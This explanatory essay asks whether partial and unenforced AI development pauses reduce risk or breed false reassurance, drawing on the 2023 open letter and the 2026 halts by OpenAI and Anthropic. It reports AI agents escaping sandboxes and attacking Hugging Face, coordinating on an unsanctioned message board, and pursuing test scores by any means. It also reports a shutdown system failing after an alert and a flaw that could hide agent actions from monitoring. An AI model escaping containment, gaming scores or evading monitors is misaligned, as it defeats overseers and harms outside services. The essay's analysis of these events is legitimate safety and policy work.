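# Partial and unenforced pauses in AI development: do they improve safety or create false reassurance?

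## What partial and unenforced pauses are

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to some or all of the work that produces more capable AI models. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far. A pause is partial if it leaves out some developers, some activities or most of the relevant period. It is unenforced if no outside body can check that developers comply and penalise those who do not. The halts of 2026 were both partial and unenforced. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped part of its training in August. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November Anthropic, the maker of Claude, put off training its next model until at least January.

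Such a pause may allow time to make AI safer, or it may persuade people that the danger has shrunk when hardly anything has changed. Which happens depends a good deal on what stopped, and understanding that takes some knowledge of how companies build their models.

### How companies build and use a frontier model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model picks up advanced skills through trial, error and feedback. The company also evaluates the model, testing what it can do and whether it behaves dangerously, and eventually releases it to customers. When Google (2023) first presented Gemini, the model was still in training, and Google promised further training and safety tests before any release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a talk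 covered by SiliconANGLE (2023) that the company waited six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it.

Companies can use a finished model themselves during those months, often well before the public can. This is known as internal deployment. One important use is AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines this as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. According to the report, frontier companies often use new models for this work before releasing them. If models come to build more capable successors, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

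A company can halt any one of these stages and continue the rest. If it stops only pretraining, it can still train its last pretrained model further with reinforcement learning, have that model write code and design experiments, and sell access to it. Anthropic's delay was of this kind. Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that AI R&D continued. If a company stops only reinforcement learning, it can still pretrain its next model. If it stops only releases, the public sees nothing new for a while, but the company's researchers may be working with a better model every month.

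Even a very broad pause leaves some AI development running. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by a former OpenAI researcher, considers a rule requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would make frontier training impossible. But the group concedes that companies might generate training data in advance and store it, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

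### Five questions to ask of a pause

The word "pause" covers many different arrangements, so it helps to ask of each one who stops, what they stop, for how long, who checks, and what happens if someone breaches it.

Under a waiting period, a company may train a new model but may not use it to improve later models until a fixed time has passed. Proposals differ on how long this should be. Lifland quotes a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first; Anthropic itself will try 14 days voluntarily. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months. The rule must also define when the period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers set by training). The developer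 may then use that version only for safety testing, initially for 10 days, though the period might later rise to 90. It may continue training the same version during this time.

Checks and penalties can partly substitute for each other. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power if the government is willing to punish cheating harshly, though it would still prefer auditors who have the same access as a privileged employee. A promise without checks or penalties depends on the company's reputation.

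The broadest type of pause is a halt in several countries at once. Semafor describes one such plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China would cooperate on a temporary pause of frontier research. Fudan University summarises a similar proposal for frontier laboratories in different countries to suspend work together, provided verification is effective.

| Pause | Who stops | What stops | For how long | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
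|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter (requested) | All AI labs | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | "Verifiable", but no checker named | None named |
| One-company training halt | One developer | One stage of training | Weeks, in the 2026 cases | The company, unless it lets outsiders in | Reputation |
| Waiting period in law (proposed) | Frontier companies in one country | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60–90 days at first | Auditors or a public agency | Legal penalty, still to be set |
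| Verified international halt (proposed) | Frontier developers in several countries | Frontier research and training | As long as the parties agree | Verifiers whom the parties accept | Whatever the agreement lays down |

In the table, broader pauses are not always better enforced. The open letter asked every lab to stop for half a year but had almost no means of enforcement. A waiting period stops far less, but a company that ignored one could face a penalty.

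### The 2023 open letter

The letter in the first row, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is the best-known request for a pause. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme technological risks, published it in March of that year. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, but the letter did not specify how to verify it. If there was no quick agreement, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside audits.

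The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that research in general and products already on the market could continue, and that the request concerned a very small number of developers. A "more powerful" system could be defined as one whose training run used more than a set amount of computation. The organisers argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They admitted that it was also too short to put the rules they wanted in place, but hoped the pause would build the political will for them.

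No pause followed. Within days Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, declined to commit to one (Mollman, 2023). In April Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next-generation model. Six months after the letter, Gizmodo (2023) found that the industry was speeding up. Meta had released new models, OpenAI was adding speech and image recognition to its GPT model, Amazon had promised up to $4 billion to Anthropic, and Musk had founded his own AI company four months after signing the letter.

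That list somewhat overstates the defiance. The signatories had not asked anyone to stop investing, founding companies or adding features to existing models. Gemini is more likely to have conflicted with the letter, though Google did not say in May whether it would surpass GPT-4. If Altman's statement was accurate, OpenAI was for a time doing roughly what the letter asked, though on its own schedule and for its own reasons. Outsiders had only his word for this. A verifiable pause would have let them check whether each company was complying.

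The fallback failed too, since no government imposed a moratorium. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, but Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's director, called them "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). The Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited hearings in Congress, a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and polls showing widespread concern as progress. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said there had been plenty of talk and no new laws.

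No pause took place, so the episode is poor evidence about how a pause affects risk, but it does bear on what people believe. Axios judged that the debate over the letter had deepened public unease, which is the opposite of false reassurance. People may well grow more worried when they hear experts plead for a halt, but they may relax if they hear that a company has halted.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers had little to study. He thinks today's models are different, and that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

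### Pausing and pacing

However, the term for what Amodei wants is "pacing", which means deliberately slowing progress in capabilities without stopping it. The term spread in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a halt, and they noted that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

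People who use the word "pacing" disagree about how much it includes. For Amodei, it "does not mean halting model training"; he wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announces his company's delay, he goes further and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when models above a given capability appear, and its first option is a temporary pause. The think tank IFP finds the term vague. It would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI R&D and, once a company crossed one, steer people and computing power towards safety research or wider use of existing models. IFP adds that AI R&D under this approach might still improve capabilities much faster than it does today.

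"Pace" can therefore mean anything from a full stop to frontier training to progress that is faster than today's. A voter or legislator who hears that the industry has agreed to "pace" itself learns very little. People who share the same fears also disagree about whether to pause or slow down. Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to gain time for negotiations with China, and regards slower progress as second best.

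### How a weak pause could lower or raise risk

The simplest benefit of a pause is that dangerous capabilities arrive later, which gives everyone longer to prepare. A company can also use the time for safety work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic gave this as the main purpose of its own delay. The company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that a model reliably does what its developers intend. Pausing also gives a company practice. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly because the company will learn how to run one. Finally, a pause may build trust. The organisers of the 2023 letter expected that a public commitment by all labs would relieve the pressure on each to keep racing, and Lifland hopes that an American pause would show China that the United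 States is serious.

Some of the delay may be lost afterwards, however. Chips, ideas and money keep accumulating during a halt in training, and a company that resumes with more of all three may progress faster than before. This catch-up, also known as overhang, is one reason annawang would restrict the use of new models rather than their training. A company that stops alone also gives up part of its lead. According to Fortune (2026), experts think no single company can credibly slow down, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. In the passage on Anthropic's delay, Amodei says the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart.

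A third danger is concealment. A company under pressure to look restrained may continue in private or under another label, leaving outsiders knowing less about its work than before. The last danger is that the public and lawmakers may see less need for rules if they believe developers have stopped voluntarily.

People usually mean this last route when they speak of false reassurance, but the charge is easy to make and needs a testable definition. A pause creates false reassurance when it lowers perceived risk by more than it lowers actual risk, and someone therefore takes fewer precautions, such as a senator who drops a bill or a manager who cuts a security budget. This definition excludes mistaken beliefs that change nobody's conduct and cuts in precautions that would have happened anyway.

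A pause can do net harm if it creates false reassurance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI disaster over some period is 10%, and that a pause lowers it to 9.5% while the public believes it has fallen to 5%. Lawmakers then abandon a bill that would have cut the risk by two percentage points. Without the pause, the bill would have passed and the risk would be 8% instead of 9.5%. In general, a pause does net harm whenever the precautions abandoned because of it would have removed more risk than the pause removes directly. A weak pause removes little risk, so even slight complacency can cancel its benefit.

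Because the definition concerns changes in belief, someone who had thought the risk far too high can overreact to a pause and still end up nearer the truth. Comparing *p* with *d* is therefore the better guide to harm.

Researchers can measure most of this. They can survey people before and after an announcement to measure perceived risk, and track votes, budgets and staffing to see what happens to precautions. Actual risk is much harder to measure because nobody can observe the probability of a disaster that has not happened. The closest substitutes are estimates of how long a pause delays dangerous capabilities and records of the safety work a company completes in the meantime. An experimenter can test whether the announcement itself changes people's minds by telling one group about a voluntary pause, telling another group nothing, and asking both how strongly they want regulation.

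## What AI companies halted in 2026 and what continued

No company stopped in response to the 2023 letter, so the best evidence on the effects of a weak pause comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work at least four times. Three of these halts came after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) took unauthorised actions on the internet. The fourth, Anthropic's delay of its next model, was not prompted by such an incident.

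### The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's first halt

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep models off the internet. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down.

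OpenAI first said that the agents saw Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data for completing their test (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). A more detailed study came in August from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Redwood Research, another outside group that OpenAI brought in, also thought the agents were trying to get a high score and had no longer-term plan (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

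If the evaluators are right that training had taught the models to pursue scores by any means that worked, a better sandbox would solve only part of the problem, because it would not change that tendency.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two halts. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with a possible route to the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. Separately, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

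Companies have good reason to halt reinforcement learning first. A model does not act on anything during pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it repeatedly attempts tasks, often with real tools, and can do damage long before the company releases it. Halting this stage temporarily removes that hazard.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during its two-week pause, and it did not mention any halt to pretraining. The pause applied to models meant for release, so, read literally, it did not cover models trained only for research. Parts of the halt lasted longer than two weeks, however, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18.

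OpenAI announced the pause the same day. The company gave no exact dates, but Kahn places the two weeks in late July, so the pause must have ended before the public heard of it. ABC News nevertheless reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, and its readers could easily have thought the pause had not yet started.

### The measures of August 18

OpenAI grouped its changes under security, monitoring and alignment. For security, it required stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code and added barriers between risky work and the internet, so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. It was also building automated tests in which its own models continuously attack these barriers.

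Before the monitoring changes, OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

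OpenAI said it would apply its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, improve the models that assign rewards, and train more against behaviour that exploits flaws in the scoring. It also wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it started the largest run. This main condition for resuming was vague because OpenAI did not say how much evidence would suffice or name anyone outside the company who would judge it, though it said it intended to involve external organisations.

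Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the changes of pace at OpenAI and Anthropic were "a good first step". But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and he thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Three weeks later, his concern about missing controls looked well founded.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

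On August 7, while its first halt was still unfolding, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High". Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

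OpenAI continued developing Astra but paused internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026) was less impressed, pointing out in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks, although with safeguards deliberately lowered.

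By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements, but OpenAI still had a significant number of tasks on hold. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. In early September it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk (Fortune, 2026). A UK government spokesperson told ITPro that the government's AI Security Institute had tested the model before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

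OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after the warning. The company judged that the suspicion about the model was correct but released it anyway, with more safeguards than it would otherwise have had. That may have been a sensible use of the month, but anyone who took "pausing" on August 7 to mean that a model this dangerous would stay in the laboratory was mistaken. It is also unclear how much the pause delayed the release, because OpenAI had not previously published a release date.

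### Anthropic's quieter halt in August

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A few days later, the AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its tests. An outside tester had left internet access open by mistake in the first three cases, and the testers had granted it on purpose in the fourth, so the models had not broken out of a closed environment.

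On August 19, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safety guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. It also noted that neither company was stopping altogether. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly suspended its own. It also stopped reinforcement learning for several weeks in higher-risk environments (environments are the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). During the pause it built a system that blocks attempts to escape or probe a test environment and then alerts a person. By August 31 both kinds of evaluation were running again and most reinforcement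 learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or install a newer version of the system. Anthropic gave no exact dates for the pause in reinforcement learning, but its length suggests that at least part of it fell around the time the company was explaining why it did not need one.

The same post describes an earlier interruption in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Companies evidently interrupt development for safety reasons without calling it a pause, so a count based on headline announcements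 will miss some interruptions.

On September 1, the day after disclosing the summer halt, Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests, and Anthropic did not publicly explain why. Within a few weeks, the institute had examined one company's most powerful model but not the other's, and each company had decided whether the institute could test its model.

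Anthropic agreed to an outside investigation of the July incidents by METR. Investigators could read records from beyond the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who were free to share confidential information. Anthropic said the initial term was eight weeks. This access was generous, but its purpose was to find out what the models had done, not whether training had really stopped.

### The September escape and OpenAI's second halt

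On September 20, an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed the incident and a second halt to training its most advanced models. Kahn notes that the company had until then reported no such activity after July 20, so this was the first known escape since the measures announced on August 18.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported the shutdown failure.

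This halt seems to have been broader than the first. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that the company had stopped running its most capable models entirely and would not resume until it had hardened its systems. Since customers were already using GPT-6 Astra, he presumably meant models still in development. OpenAI's other business continued, and it held its annual developer conference on September 29.

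OpenAI explained the escape narrowly, as the result of "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company also told the Associated Press it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems come up. On this view, occasional pauses are a normal part of running a dangerous operation responsibly.

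Kahn saw the second escape as a sign that the steps taken after the attack on Hugging Face were insufficient. In *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI* (2026), the security commentator Matthew Rosenquist argued that AI companies are technically brilliant but lack experience and leadership in cybersecurity, which is a different discipline.

The critics have the stronger argument, although OpenAI is right that the two incidents differed enormously in scale. Hundreds of agents attacked a company in July, whereas the known harm in September was some messages to a chatbot, which the new monitoring caught quickly. But OpenAI had presented security, monitoring and alignment as three safeguards that reinforce one another. In September the agent tried to get round a restriction, the network controls let it through, and the monitoring alert did not stop it. The run continued for far longer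 than the half hour OpenAI had allowed its staff to rule out a false alarm. A single gap in the network controls explains how the agent got out, but not why it tried to or why the run continued after the alert.

The September incident may also have been larger than OpenAI reported. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

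### How OpenAI restarted

OpenAI says it resumed training on October 1. The halt therefore lasted at most eleven days, counting from the escape, or six days from its disclosure. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Besides changing the faulty control, the company barred internet access for frontier training altogether, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. It then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models under the new rules. Its main evidence came from a large test in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown holes, including a flaw in a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists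 escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that should contain whatever runs in them), new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before restarting.

This test is better evidence than a promise to do better, because a company that only wanted to look careful would probably not have searched so hard for its own mistakes. Each hole the agents found leaves one fewer for the next model to use, but it also shows that the environments were still insecure after two rounds of hardening. A more capable model may find holes that these agents missed. OpenAI also designed the test, ran it and decided that it had passed.

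That same week, on October 22, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but Reuters reported that they had not verified the fixes. The review was separate from the September escape, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI's repairs to its training environment worked, but it does show how much outsiders still had to rely on the company's word.

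In November OpenAI released two more models, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, the company had halted training twice and released two generations of frontier models.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Anthropic announced a different kind of pause. It had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but would now wait at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and described it as holding the company to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). After the first halts in August, a popular AI commentator who writes as Roon had asked the companies to act before the next loss of control rather than after it, and Anthropic appears to have done so.

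Anthropic's other research continues, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out, and customers can still use the current models. However, the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). If they stay on those projects for long, the transfer could slow capability work beyond the delayed model.

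Delaying pretraining also has a different effect from halting reinforcement learning. It postpones a stronger model but does not change how safe present models are. It would not have prevented the July attack. Its value depends on whether Anthropic has better security and alignment methods by January than it would have had in November. The company has set a restart date but has not published a test it must pass first.

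Lotz reports that the 14-day waiting period, introduced in the same essay, covers any new model that "advances the frontier". Unlike the other measures, it is a standing rule, though an experimental one. As described, it lets the company use the new model for safety research during the wait.

### The halts compared

| | OpenAI, first halt | Anthropic, summer halt | OpenAI, second halt | Anthropic, pretraining delay |
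|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face | Unauthorised access by Claude models during cyber tests | Escape on September 20 | No incident |
| Start | Late July | After the incidents; no exact date | Between September 20 and 25 | November |
| End | After two weeks for most reinforcement learning; largest run still on hold on August 18 | Mostly over by August 31 | October 1 | January at the earliest |
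| Date of announcement | August 18 | August 31 | September 25; restart on October 23 | November 30 |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; some tool use in research | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; cyber evaluations | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Released products | Other research; current models |
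| Who could check | METR and Redwood studied the attack; no named checker for the halt | METR had access to investigate the incidents | No named outside checker | Embedded evaluators work at the company; no named checker for the delay |
| Condition for resuming | New security standards; more evidence of alignment | New monitoring; manual review of some environments | Confirmed repair; more red-teaming | A date, with no published test |

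The halts in the table are some evidence that companies can slow down. OpenAI stopped and restarted its riskiest training twice in about ten weeks, and released its most capable model in between. No law required these halts, which OpenAI said came at "great cost". Competition therefore does not make every unilateral halt impossible. But all the completed halts were short, and Nolan observed that the companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety while taking care not to slow down so much that they lost customers. None of the halts has tested whether a company would stay stopped for half a year while a rival overtook it.

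It is much less clear whether an outsider could have confirmed any of these halts. The press coverage relies on the companies' own statements that training stopped, and Ortutay and Lotz cite only Amodei for the delay. METR and Redwood had real access, but they used it to study what agents did and how they might evade monitoring. To confirm a halt, an evaluator would need other evidence, such as records of the company's computing use before and during the halt. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, may be able to see whether pretraining has begun.

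The table shows that OpenAI took three weeks to announce that it had resumed training. Until then, someone who had read in September that training had stopped, and who relied on the company for updates, would have believed it was still halted. OpenAI may not have intended this, since the same thing happens whenever a company announces a halt while it is news but waits for a technical report to announce the restart. A duty to report both within a day or so would be a very small burden on the company.

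Gizmodo called the summer pauses a good place to start, but doubted that they would achieve much while market competition stayed strong. Anthropic wrote in August that an industry-wide slowdown should be "legible and verifiable", and that this requires coordination between companies and government. Its waiting period is the closest either company has come to a slowdown that outsiders can predict. Anthropic can still decide which models advance the frontier, when training counts as finished, and whether the experiment continues.

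## How much delay a partial pause causes

On November 30 Anthropic announced a six-week postponement of one model's pretraining and a 14-day waiting period for models that advance the frontier. The waiting period is shorter but may slow AI down more, since it would apply afresh to every such model. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. His estimates for the waiting period are about two to four weeks, provided it stays in force throughout takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI R&D and progress accelerates.

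The delay a pause causes therefore depends less on its length than on how much of the work towards the next dangerous model stops.

### The share of progress that stops

Suppose that several activities contribute to progress towards some milestone, and that the halted one normally supplies a share *w* of it. During a halt of length *L*, progress continues at 1 − *w* times its usual speed. By the end, the developer lacks whatever the halted activity would have supplied, which is *w* × *L* days' worth of normal progress. It reaches the milestone late by about that much:

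delay ≈ *w* × *L*

A company that stops all its work for 42 days has a *w* of 1 and loses 42 days of progress. If it stops only an activity that supplies a quarter of its progress for the same period, *w* is 0.25 and it loses 10.5 days.

Applying the same calculation in reverse to Lifland's estimate for Anthropic, a 2.5-day delay from a halt of at least 42 days means the halt stopped only about 6% of the company's progress during that time. Lifland thinks his modelling slightly understates the delay. If he is right, the true share is a little higher.

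This does not mean that pretraining contributes only 6% to AI progress. Anthropic postponed the start of one run, and its researchers can spend the six weeks improving it, so the run that begins in January may well be more efficient than the one planned for November. A ban on pretraining research as well as runs would stop a much larger share of progress.

In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading companies are so close together. That may be a fair description of Anthropic's commercial risk, but a pause can seriously hurt a company's business while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

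The formula assumes that the activities contribute independently, which is only roughly true. A company can keep improving its last pretrained model with reinforcement learning for a while. If those gains run out, the lack of a new model slows all other progress, and *w* rises towards 1. That probably wouldn't happen in six weeks, but it might in two years. The value of *w* also depends on the milestone. If more reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models is enough to reach it, a halt to pretraining may not delay it at all.

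The formula also assumes that staff and chips from the halted activity stand idle. If the company moves them to other capability work, the delay shrinks. If it moves them to safety work, as Anthropic did with some of its staff, the delay could be longer than an estimate based only on the postponed run.

The effect of accelerating progress on the delay depends on what causes the acceleration. If progress speeds up because better models do better research, a developer that has fallen behind also reaches each later speed-up late, and the delay stays at *w* × *L*. But new chips arrive whether or not a company has halted. If extra chips have doubled the developer's speed by the time it nears the milestone, it does the missed work in half the time, and the delay is only half of *w* × *L*. Work that accumulates during the halt can reduce the delay further. This calculation covers one developer,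 so it gives the date the world reaches the milestone only if no other developer gets there first.

### What the AI Futures Project's model predicts

Lifland's figures come from the AI Futures Project's computer model of takeoff. It calculates a developer's capabilities by multiplying the computation that has gone into training by the efficiency of the software, which is how much capability each unit of computation yields. Efficiency improves through research, which requires chips for experiments and labour from people and, increasingly, from AI models. Better AI models therefore speed up the research that produces their successors, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find.

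Because nobody knows the right values for many of these inputs, the forecasters run the model repeatedly with different plausible values and report the median result. They polled AI researchers to estimate one important input, how strongly software progress depends on computing power for experiments. In simulations of large cuts in computing power, uncertainty about the present rate of software progress affected the results most.

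Lifland reports the effect on two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI R&D, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The table shows their results alongside Lifland's medians.

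| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days (60 for superintelligence) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The rule applies to every new model, so the delays add up and their total can exceed a single waiting period. During each wait, the company can still use the old model and loses only the extra research the new one would have done. If the new model would make research 20% faster, for example, the company loses about a sixth of the progress it would have made during the wait, so a 14-day wait delays it by a little over two days.

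The delays are not larger because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They compare their result, a delay of about a third of a year from a 60-day wait, with Amodei's hope that pacing might add "an extra year or two".

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the 14-day rule with much simpler arithmetic. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, or less than three months. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have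 been a fairer comparison.

His calculation is deliberately generous to Anthropic. It assumes no progress during each wait (*w* = 1), and he suspects that six generations may be far too many. The model's 37 days are less than half his total, so he is surely right that the 14-day rule adds little delay. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, nevertheless calls it "non-negligible", and changing only one internal rule adds two to four weeks, compared with two or three days from postponing a whole training run.

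Häggström objects even more to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer period of 60 to 90 days without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Whether a longer wait at Anthropic alone would delay the outcome depends on what its rivals do.

All these numbers are rough. Lifland's results agree with Gould and Bostock's, but both analyses used the same model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic's actual rule covers only models that advance the frontier.

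Events also won't show whether the estimates were right. One forecaster in *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a median date of May 2027 for the full automation of AI R&D, and the others give medians later that year. When forecasts differ by months, nobody will be able to detect a two-week delay in hindsight. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days estimated for each.

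### How a waiting period works

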